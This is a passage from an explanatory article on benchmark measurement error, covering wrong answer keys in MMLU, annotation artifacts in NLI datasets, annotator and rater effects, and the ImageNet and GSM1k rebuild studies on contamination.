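| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The key is therefore wrong for about one in 70 questions, a much lower rate than the total for all faults. The other faults also affect scores, but less predictably. For example, if two options are correct, a good model may still happen to choose the official one.

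Of the 107 wrong keys that the experts found, 33 were in Virology and 21 in College Chemistry, while 29 subjects had none. Many of the Virology errors are on easy questions, such as how to describe a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the questions were extracted from a textbook. In College Chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the original option D disappeared. One Formal Logic question has two equivalent formulas as options, differing only in their brackets, but only one counts as correct.

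Experts who check the questions can also make mistakes. In five subjects, Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a question had a fault, kappa was 1.0 for Formal Logic but 0.67 for Virology, so the count of faulty questions in Virology, the worst subject, is one of the less certain counts.

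The paper's claims about rankings are less well supported than its error counts. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in Virology when only sound questions were counted. But the 16th place is among all the models on a public leaderboard, while the first place is among only ten models and tied with three others. Only 43 Virology questions were sound, and the ten models' scores on them range from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions.

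Errors in the key cannot explain GPT-4's supposed fall from 91% on Human Sexuality to 43% on the subject's 83 sound questions. The subject has 131 questions, so a model that scores 91% gets at most 12 wrong and must get at least 71 of any 83 right, or about 86%. Something other than the key must differ between the two figures.

### Twelve models against the key

On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint on a different way to find wrong keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They picked out the questions on which all twelve models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one.

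Yue and Vance concluded that the key was wrong on 63 of the 69 questions and left the other six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new.

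One disputed question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the official key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard answer in economics, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

### Why 63 is a minimum

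Yue and Vance's list includes a wrong key only if all twelve models choose the same alternative. It misses a wrong key if even one model answers carelessly or has memorised the official answer. It also misses wrong keys on questions so hard that the models give different answers, and on questions where the models make the same mistake as the key.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of Yue and Vance's questions, but the twelve models were unanimous against the original key on only 34 of them. The search missed the other 51, or 60%. The 63 wrong keys it found are 1.17% of the 5,406 questions, so the true share is at least that high. Adding the 51 missed errors raises the count to 114 and the minimum share to 2.1%.

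Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The search caught 40% of the wrong keys in MMLU-Redux. If it caught the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9%. This assumes that the models are no more likely to catch an error the experts caught than one they missed. Blatant errors are probably easier for both to catch, in which case 158 is too low.

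### The effect on a score

The earlier formula for random key errors assumed that a model's wrong answers spread evenly over the other options. A more general version replaces that assumption with r, the chance that the model's answer matches the key when the key is wrong. If p is the model's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong keys, and the questions with wrong keys are as hard as the others, then

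observed accuracy = p(1 − e) + e·r.

The score is too low by p minus this, which simplifies to e(p − r).

Take a model with a true accuracy of 95%, use the floor of 63 wrong keys in 5,406, and set r at 5%. Its expected score is

0.95 × 0.98835 + 0.01165 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9395,

a fall of 1.05 points. The item bootstrap for a score of 93.95% on 5,406 questions has a half-width of

1.96 × √(0.9395 × 0.0605/5,406) ≈ 0.0064,

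or 0.64 points. The interval runs from 93.3% to 94.6% and misses the true accuracy.

The value of r makes little difference. A model that is wrong 5% of the time cannot match wrong keys more than 5% of the time unless it has learned them, and if r were zero, the fall would be 1.11 points. The fall depends far more on e. It is 1.9 points with the 114 known errors and 2.6 points with the rough estimate of 158. For the full test of 14,042 questions, MMLU-Redux's estimate of 1.42% implies a fall of 1.3 points, about three times the half-width of 0.4.

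Yue and Vance's twelve models each lost 61/5,406, or 1.13 points, because they got no credit for right answers on 61 questions. All twelve lost the same amount, so these errors do not change the differences between their scores. A search that requires all the models to agree finds the wrong keys that lower every score equally. The 51 wrong keys it missed are more likely to change the ranking, since the models may have answered those questions differently.

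### Why it matters more near the ceiling

The loss e(p − r) grows with accuracy, while sampling error shrinks as scores approach 100%. The table uses e = 63/5,406 and again assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the three incorrect options, so r = (1 − p)/3. The last column gives the share of the model's answers marked wrong that are actually correct.

| True accuracy | Points lost | Bootstrap half-width | Correct answers among recorded mistakes |
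|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9% (GPT-3's score) | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1% |
| 75% | 0.78 | 1.17 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.09 | 0.64 | 18% |
| 99% | 1.15 | 0.39 | 54% |

At 99% accuracy, more than half of the model's apparent errors are due to wrong answers in the official key. A developer who studied those errors to improve the model would mostly be studying mistakes in MMLU's key.

Models near the ceiling are also close together, so a smaller disturbance can change their order. The recorded gap between models A and B is

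(1 − e)(p_A − p_B) + e(r_A − r_B).

When e is 1.17%, B scores higher than a better model A if r_B exceeds r_A by more than 85 times A's true lead. If that lead is half a point, r_B must be about 42 points higher than r_A. Under these assumptions, r can't differ by nearly that much between two models that are right 95% of the time and have not learned the key, so key errors would reverse their order only if they were almost tied.

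Memorisation makes such a difference possible. Suppose A has a true accuracy of 95.5% and was not trained on the key. B has a true accuracy of 95.0% but has memorised enough of the key to match 80% of the wrong answers. A scores 94.4% and B scores 94.8%, before counting any gain from memorisation on questions with correct keys. In the extreme case, a model that reproduces the whole key scores 100%. A model that answers every question correctly scores at most 98.8%, so any higher score on these questions must include matches with wrong keys. Counting the 114 known errors lowers that limit to 97.9%.

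In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of memorisation, reasoning that models should not be able to match the key on faulty questions. But 11 of the 18 faulty questions in Professional Law and 9 of the 13 in Formal Logic have more than one correct option, so a model can match the key on these without having seen it. Only three of the 31 faulty questions have a wrong key, which is too few to show anything about memorisation.

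Real corrections have had very different effects on rankings. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark revision that moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, dropping 125 flagged questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points, but the only change in ranking was that two tied models separated. The scores rose partly because the audit concentrated on questions that the models had missed or disagreed about. Still, a stable order is expected when errors in the key lower every model's score by about the same amount.

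### Could twelve models share a mistake?

Yue and Vance's search is only useful if the models are usually right when they all disagree with the key. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt that they are. People in a crowd draw on different experiences, so many of their errors cancel, but language models learn from overlapping text and are trained towards similar goals. When one model gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too, so agreement among twelve models from three companies is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent sources.

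Models do get the same items wrong, though bad labels can exaggerate how often. *Taxi* (2026) analysed four agents that judged whether 2,737 warnings from code-checking software were genuine. All four disagreed with the label on 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one repository whose labels may be faulty. Excluding that repository left 309, when 65 would be expected. Some of this excess would occur even without a shared misconception, because some warnings are harder than others for any agent.

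A question that every model gets wrong may just be hard. If they all choose the same alternative, that is much stronger evidence against the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 missed the same 160 questions, but their agreement on a wrong answer varied widely between questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option. For six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

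How far to trust agreement also depends on how often models unite against a correct key. Let a be the chance that all the models unite against a wrong key, and b the chance that they unite on one wrong option when the key is right. The share of unanimous disputes in which the key is at fault is then

e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b).

On Yue and Vance's questions, a is about 40%, judging by the errors already in MMLU-Redux. Even if the key is right on all six unresolved questions, b is only 6 in about 5,300, or 0.1%, and the key is still wrong in 63 of the 69 disputes, or 91%. Shared mistakes could be much more common on a harder test. If b were 1%, with e at 2% and a still at 40%, the key would be wrong in only 45% of disputes.

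These figures depend on the 63 verdicts being correct. The 34 that overlap with MMLU-Redux are the most convincing, because Gema and colleagues' experts had worked from original sources and textbooks two years earlier. The other 29 rest on the newer review. Many of the verdicts would have to be wrong for the objection to hold for MMLU, but it is stronger elsewhere.

In the medical study, all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same answer. An audit upheld a complaint about the question or its key in 59 of the 94 cases (63%), and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer in only 45. Eight out of twelve is a looser standard than unanimity, and many medical questions have a defensible second answer. The reviewer was also a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and could share the other models' mistakes. However, it did not see their answers,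 and a second reviewer was instructed to defend the key.

Agreement is an even less reliable guide when the official answer is partly a matter of taste. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) includes a manual check of 27 items on which every generative model tested disagreed with the reference answer. Some were mislabelled. In others, both candidate answers reached the same correct result, and the reference answer differed only in using plain text instead of mathematical typesetting.

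Agreement among models is best used to choose which questions a person should check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with statistics exams. It took every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam papers. Two questions had wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions checked were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question the models had not seen.

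## Crowd-written inference tests: the habits of a few annotators

A benchmark can have a large shared error even if every answer in its key is right. If the item writers had habits that give away the answers, a model can score well without much of the skill the test is meant to measure. The best-known examples are SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) and its successor, MultiNLI. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral).

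### Sentences written to order

About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote SNLI's hypotheses (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). The workers produced most of the corpus's 570,152 pairs this way, and 10,000 of the pairs form the test set.

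According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), MultiNLI's developers used much the same method, but they hired an organised group of workers and took the premises from ten genres, including fiction and telephone speech.

### Guessing the label from half the item

Nobody can tell whether the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" contradicts a premise they haven't seen. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Two 2018 papers tested this. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) used a simple program that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues) used a neural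 network that reads the words in order.

| Test | Most common label | Word counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The network's MultiNLI figures come from the development sets, and the other figures come from the test sets. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) reports that each MultiNLI set has 2,000 items from each of five genres. With 10,000 items, the confidence interval's half-width is about one point, so the choice of items can't explain an excess of 17 to 35 points.

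The clues were mostly shortcuts for writing quickly. Someone who is asleep isn't doing whatever the caption describes, so "sleeping" was an easy way to contradict almost any photo. "Cat" was another, because many of the photos showed dogs. In the SNLI data that Poliak's group analysed, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a reason or purpose. Entailed hypotheses were often short and used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Both words are in the example from the instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers. Even the five words most strongly associated with contradiction each appeared in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so no single word could identify many of them.

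Gururangan's group then divided the test items into an Easy set, which the word-count program got right, and a Hard set, which it got wrong. The best of three models that were given both sentences scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The item bootstrap confidence interval for the 86.5% score has a half-width of only 0.7 points.

The 13.8-point drop probably overstates the shared error, though. The Hard set includes many items whose wording suggests the wrong label, so using the clues lowers a model's score there, while it raises the score on the full test. Accuracy on a test without clues would probably lie between 72.7% and 86.5%.

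The three models ranked in the same order on the Hard items as on the full test. They had all trained on data with the same clues, so all three scores were too high. Comparing them with a model that had never trained on SNLI would be less reliable, because that model would not have learned which words go with which label.

Such clues also appear in hypotheses that weren't written to order. Poliak and colleagues tested ten data sets, and on six their network did better than always guessing the most common label. Some of the six had hypotheses generated by a program, and on one of those the network scored 86.6%, six points above the best published result. Part of its accuracy came from ordinary knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

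### A few authors, many items

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied how much individual annotators affected model performance. They used BERT, a standard language model of the time, on MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. In one experiment, they trained BERT without the items written by five of the less prolific annotators, tested it on those items, and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size. They did this for five different groups of annotators.

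| Data set | Items | Authors | Written by the top five authors | Change in accuracy on unseen authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |

The individual OpenBookQA figures are noisy because each group of annotators wrote only about 40 to 130 items, but accuracy fell for all five groups. One annotator wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT could identify that person's questions quite reliably. Adding the annotator's identity to BERT's input for each item raised its accuracy on all three data sets, by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

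A low score on a new author's items might mean only that the items are hard. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one major author's items into the training data, which should have made little difference if difficulty were the only problem. In CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy on the author's other items rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had scored lower because it had not learned the author's habits. In MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that its authors' items differed mainly in difficulty.

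### What happens when the analyst redraws authors

Suppose that 10 authors write 1,000 items each and a model scores 80%. The item bootstrap gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 0.4 points and a confidence interval half-width of 0.8 points.

Now suppose that the model's average score varies between authors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between two items by the same author is then 0.04²/0.16 = 0.01. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11. The standard error is √11 times as large, or 1.3 points, and the half-width is 2.6 points. The 10,000 items give about as much precision as 910 independent ones.

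A cluster bootstrap that resamples the ten authors gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way, which is slightly too narrow because there are so few clusters. Using the t distribution gives a margin of 3.0 points.

These numbers are realistic. When Geva's group tested BERT on each of the top five annotators in turn, the differences from a random split had a standard deviation of about 5 points in CommonsenseQA and 3 in MultiNLI. Some of that spread comes from leaving the annotator out of training. Although CommonsenseQA has 132 annotators, the top five wrote so much of it that its average score is no steadier against annotator effects than if ten annotators had written equal shares. The figure of ten is one divided by the sum of the annotators' squared shares.

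Redrawing authors makes sense if the score should say something about text by other people. But it only covers the ways in which these authors differ. Suppose that they all worked from one set of instructions, and that an example in it taught everyone a habit that raises the model's score by 5 points. Like any equal shift, this moves the whole interval up by 5 points without widening it. Hiring more authors doesn't help:

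| Authors × items each | Half-width, redrawing items | Half-width, redrawing authors | Error from the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |

SNLI had about six times as many crowd workers writing its hypotheses as MultiNLI, but more of its labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

### Habits that come from the instructions

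In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) searched for such habits in 14 language benchmarks. They identified the most common word pattern in the examples shown to each benchmark's workers. On average, 73% of the examples followed it, and so did about 60% of the items the workers then wrote. In one part of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, every example was a "how long" question, as were 88% of the items. When the group collected new questions for MC-TACO and one other benchmark without showing workers any examples, the patterns became much less common. This is better evidence that the examples cause the habit than the resemblance in SNLI is.

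The effect on scores was more modest. Smaller models trained on the full data averaged 56.4 points on items that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. Larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4, and on some benchmarks the items without the pattern were easier.

Quoref, a reading test, had one of the bigger gaps. The larger model scored 92.1 on questions like "What is the name of…" and 81.1 on the others. About 60% of the test questions follow this pattern, which gives an overall score of 87.7. If only 20% of the questions people ask followed it, a score weighted to match would be 83.3. Nobody knows the real share, and Parmar and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to measure.

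### When annotators honestly disagree

An annotator's bias is one person's habit repeated across many items, while honest disagreement occurs when different people read the same item differently. Bowman and colleagues illustrate such disagreement with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but not if there were two boats.

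Four more people labelled each of 56,941 SNLI pairs, including the whole test set. All five labels, counting the author's, agreed on only 58.3% of them. The majority overruled the author on 6.8%, and 2% had no majority, so Bowman's group left them out of the scoring. Some of the remaining labels could easily have been different with other annotators. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a pair neutral, a panel of five has only a 68% chance of producing a majority for neutral.

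If annotators' disagreements are independent from item to item, the item bootstrap already includes the noise they add. Significance tests can also use the individual labels instead of treating the majority as certain. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) simulated tests with 1,000 items and five responses per item, and compared six ways of resampling items and responses. Variation in the responses had a large effect on the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the two models were equally good. The choice of method mattered most when the models were similar in performance.

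The same people usually label many items, so the labels aren't independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulated models, one of which had 30% of its responses changed at random, using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, redrawing raters separately for each conversation gave a p-value of 0.019, while redrawing each rater together with all their ratings gave 0.045. In a set of social media comments, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20. Keeping these batches together when resampling raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

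Ignoring who gave which rating can also produce spurious findings. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a collection of ratings with demographic details about the raters. All the significant effects in the original analysis disappeared once the model included a separate baseline for each annotator.

### Strict and lenient raters

Where people score answers, some are consistently stricter than others. Educational testing has a standard correction, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

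log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here P_k is the probability that the rater gives k points, θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k points. On a pass-or-fail scale, if one rater passes an answer 80% of the time, a rater who is one unit stricter passes it about 60% of the time.

The effect of rater severity varies a lot between studies. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), it was negligible, with a variance between raters of 0.0014 against 2.80 for the remaining error. In *L2-Bench*, a benchmark for language teaching, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that it accounted for 27–33% of the variance when teachers and other practitioners rated the benchmark's tasks rather than the models. They also warn that their intervals of about 0.7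 points either way leave out errors from the rubric and the automated judge. They think the 1.4-point gap at the top of their table could be within the error from those two sources.

If every rater scores every model, even large differences in how strictly the raters score mostly cancel out in the ranking. They matter when one model happens to get the lenient raters.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, directly tested how graders' severity affects a ranking, using twelve language models to grade essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. The study ranked the graders by how closely they agreed with human scores. Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 pairs, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could produce one of 0.107. The test would have missed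 any effect smaller than about 0.11. It also ranked graders rather than the models they might grade, so it is only indirect evidence about leaderboards.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found that correcting for raters changed a ranking of models considerably. Fifteen people had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. On the raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries ranked just above one trained with human feedback. But those two had already swapped places under a simpler statistical model with no term for rater severity, and most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so differences in strictness should largely have cancelled out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the sources separately because the joint model could not be estimated, and separate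 fits may not put the sources on the same scale. The new order may therefore be due more to how the sources were fitted than to strict or lenient raters.

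## GSM8K and ImageNet: what happened when the tests were built again

Correcting for raters or checking an answer key deals with one suspected fault at a time. A broader check is to rebuild the whole benchmark the same way, run the same models on it and see whether the scores agree. Two careful rebuilds stand out, one of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s, and one of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

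Even if nothing is wrong, the new score will fall outside the old 95% interval more than 5% of the time, because it has sampling error of its own. If both tests have the same number of items, the difference between the scores has a standard error √2 times that of either score, and the new score lands inside the old interval only 83% of the time. ImageNet had 50,000 old test images and 10,000 new ones, which lowers the figure to 58%. A fairer yardstick is the half-width for the difference,

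1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of items. A shift several times larger than this must have some cause besides the draw of items.

### Ten thousand new photographs

ImageNet's developers collected candidate photos from Flickr and similar sites, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated both steps in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took Flickr photos from about the same period, mixed in original test images, and showed them to workers in grids of 48, with at least ten workers for each image. They then calculated each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked it. For each class, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies were spread like those of the originals, and removed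 mislabelled ones by hand.

Every model did much worse on the new images, with an average drop of 11.8 points. The best one, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The interval around its original score ran from 82.5% to 83.2%, and the interval around its drop extends about 0.9 points in each direction. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points.

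The order of the models hardly changed. Of the eight ImageNet models in the paper's main table, none moved more than three places. A straight line fits the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so a three-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 3.3 points on the new one. ImageNet still worked for choosing between two networks, but the 82.9% score overestimated accuracy on fresh photos of the same kind by more than ten points.

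To look for a cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write A for accuracy, S and S′ for the old and new tests, and D and D′ for the pools they came from. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of reusing a test. Developers had spent years keeping whatever scored well on the same 50,000 images, which could make those images easier for their models than others from the same pool. The middle bracket is the difference between the old and new image pools. The last is the new test's sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point.

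The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If reuse were the main cause, they should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the pools, though they acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which they could not detect from their data.

They also built two other versions of the new test. The second version used only images with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. The third used the ten most-selected images in each class, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three versions contain correctly labelled photos from the same Flickr pool, yet the choice of selection rule moved the average score by 14 points, roughly the full range of scores among the networks that came after AlexNet.

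Why would the order survive such a large change? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Model j has skill s_j, and the images vary in difficulty with mean μ and variance σ². The model's accuracy is then

Φ( (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

with Φ the same normal-curve function as in the BCa formula. Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy but can never swap two models. It fits surprisingly well. PNASNet's drop corresponds to a shift of 0.36 inside the brackets, and the same shift predicts 42% for AlexNet, close to its actual 44%.

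### Images that got lucky

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. Suppose eight of the ten pick a photo. If it comes from ImageNet, it has already passed one screening, so it is probably a clear picture. If it comes from the unscreened Flickr pool, where most candidates are worse, it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that happened to get generous workers. Matching images with equal estimates therefore pairs good old images with somewhat worse new ones. The errors in the estimates average zero, but matching on those estimates still produces a bias.

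In a simplified version of their model, the new test is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the unscreened Flickr distribution. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the Flickr pool. In the paper's example, α = β = 2, and ten workers give a test that is 71% ImageNet and 29% unscreened Flickr. Adding workers raises the ImageNet share, but no finite number brings it to 100%.

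Engstrom and colleagues then had about 40 new workers look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in Recht's readings the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. The new study screened its workers more strictly, which could explain why both figures rose, so the group also repeated the matching on Recht's raw data. Using only five workers' readings per image widened the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the readings caused it.

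How much of the drop remains depends on the correction:

- Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker readings leaves 5.7 of the original 11.7 points.
- Correcting for the noise still in those readings with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each worker left out in turn, leaves 4.6.
- Fitting an explicit model of the true selection frequencies leaves 3.6, with an interval of 1.5 points either way.

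The last figure is the paper's main result. Its bootstrap interval does not include uncertainty about which of these methods to use, although the researchers give reasons to think that the first two under-correct. The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 in their reanalysis to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that newer models lost less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. There is still no sign that they lost more, which is the point that matters for the argument about reuse.

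Nobody has fully explained the remaining 3.6 points. One possible explanation is that the original images have passed two rounds of screening, years apart and by slightly different standards, while the new ones have passed only one. Another is overuse of the original test.

The correction also shows that a rebuilt test can have a shared error of its own. Here that error was roughly eight points, and the interval of about one point around each new score did not reflect it. A second test can reveal that at least one of two scores is off, but researchers still have to work out which.

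### 1,205 new arithmetic problems

Language models raise a further worry because they train on text from the internet, where the benchmarks are. To check whether this had affected GSM8K scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new test, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The company Scale AI paid people in the United States to write the problems and banned them from using chatbots.

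Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one of that length. The mix of step counts matched GSM8K's. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the solver's answer differed from the writer's. That cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a further audit left 1,375. The new answers tended to be larger numbers than GSM8K's, which are harder for language models, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answer sizes similar.

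Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- **Telling them apart.** People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing.
- **Solving them.** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems, and 4.4 under the same conditions with the new ones.
- **Older models.** Two models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

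These checks are weaker than they look. With 14 people, the difference in solving speed is uncertain by about three quarters of a problem either way, so the tests could still differ in difficulty by several points. One of the two older models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test, too few to show much about their relative difficulty. The best evidence that GSM1k is no harder comes from the main results. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about as well on it as on GSM8K, or better, and a harder test should have lowered their scores too.

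### Which models did worse

Zhang's group tested 63 models. The table gives the range of changes within some of the main families.

| Family | Models | Change from GSM8K to GSM1k, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | −8.0 to −3.5 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | −6.4 to −3.4 |
| Phi | 6 | −6.3 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | −6.2 to −1.1 |
| Gemma | 4 | −4.3 to +0.1 |
| Mistral | 10 | −3.5 to +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
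| Claude | 4 | −0.9 to +2.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.6 to +3.8 |

By the paper's z-scores, scores fell significantly for 17 of the 63 models and rose significantly for two, at the two-sided 5% level. We would expect one or two of each from sampling error alone.

Most of the Mistral drops are too small to be significant individually, and Zhang and colleagues rely on the pattern across the family, in which nine out of ten models fell. All the models answered the same problems, so if the GSM1k problems were slightly harder by chance, the scores would all have fallen together. The comparison with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models makes the pattern persuasive, because they answered the same problems too.

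Individual results also depend on the prompt. The standard prompt shows the model five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. With a prompt that uses examples from elsewhere, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by 2.3 points instead of 6.2. DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model went from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 6.4, and its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, so the standard prompt had clearly not measured its arithmetic. The broad division between families appears with both prompts, and so do some of the largest drops. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained on step-by-step solutions, lost a little over seven points with either prompt.

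A drop does not mean that a model can only recite. Phi-2, which lost 6.3 points, still solved half of the new problems.

### Memory or practice?

A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average probability per character that each model gave the GSM8K test problems, and compared this with the model's drop in score on the rebuilt test. The rank correlation was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The paper also calls 0.36 a squared correlation, but its other statistics fit a rank correlation better.) This correlation accounts for about 13% of the variation in ranks, which is some evidence of memorisation but leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

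Some models don't fit this pattern. Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test problems the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the problems a fairly low probability. Its training on synthetic solutions may have taught it GSM8K's usual lines of reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without any leak, for instance by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

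The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the new problems even if their training data was contaminated. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

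A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a model has memorised a share c of the test and would otherwise get a share p of the problems right. If the memorised problems are of ordinary difficulty, its score rises by

c(1 − p),

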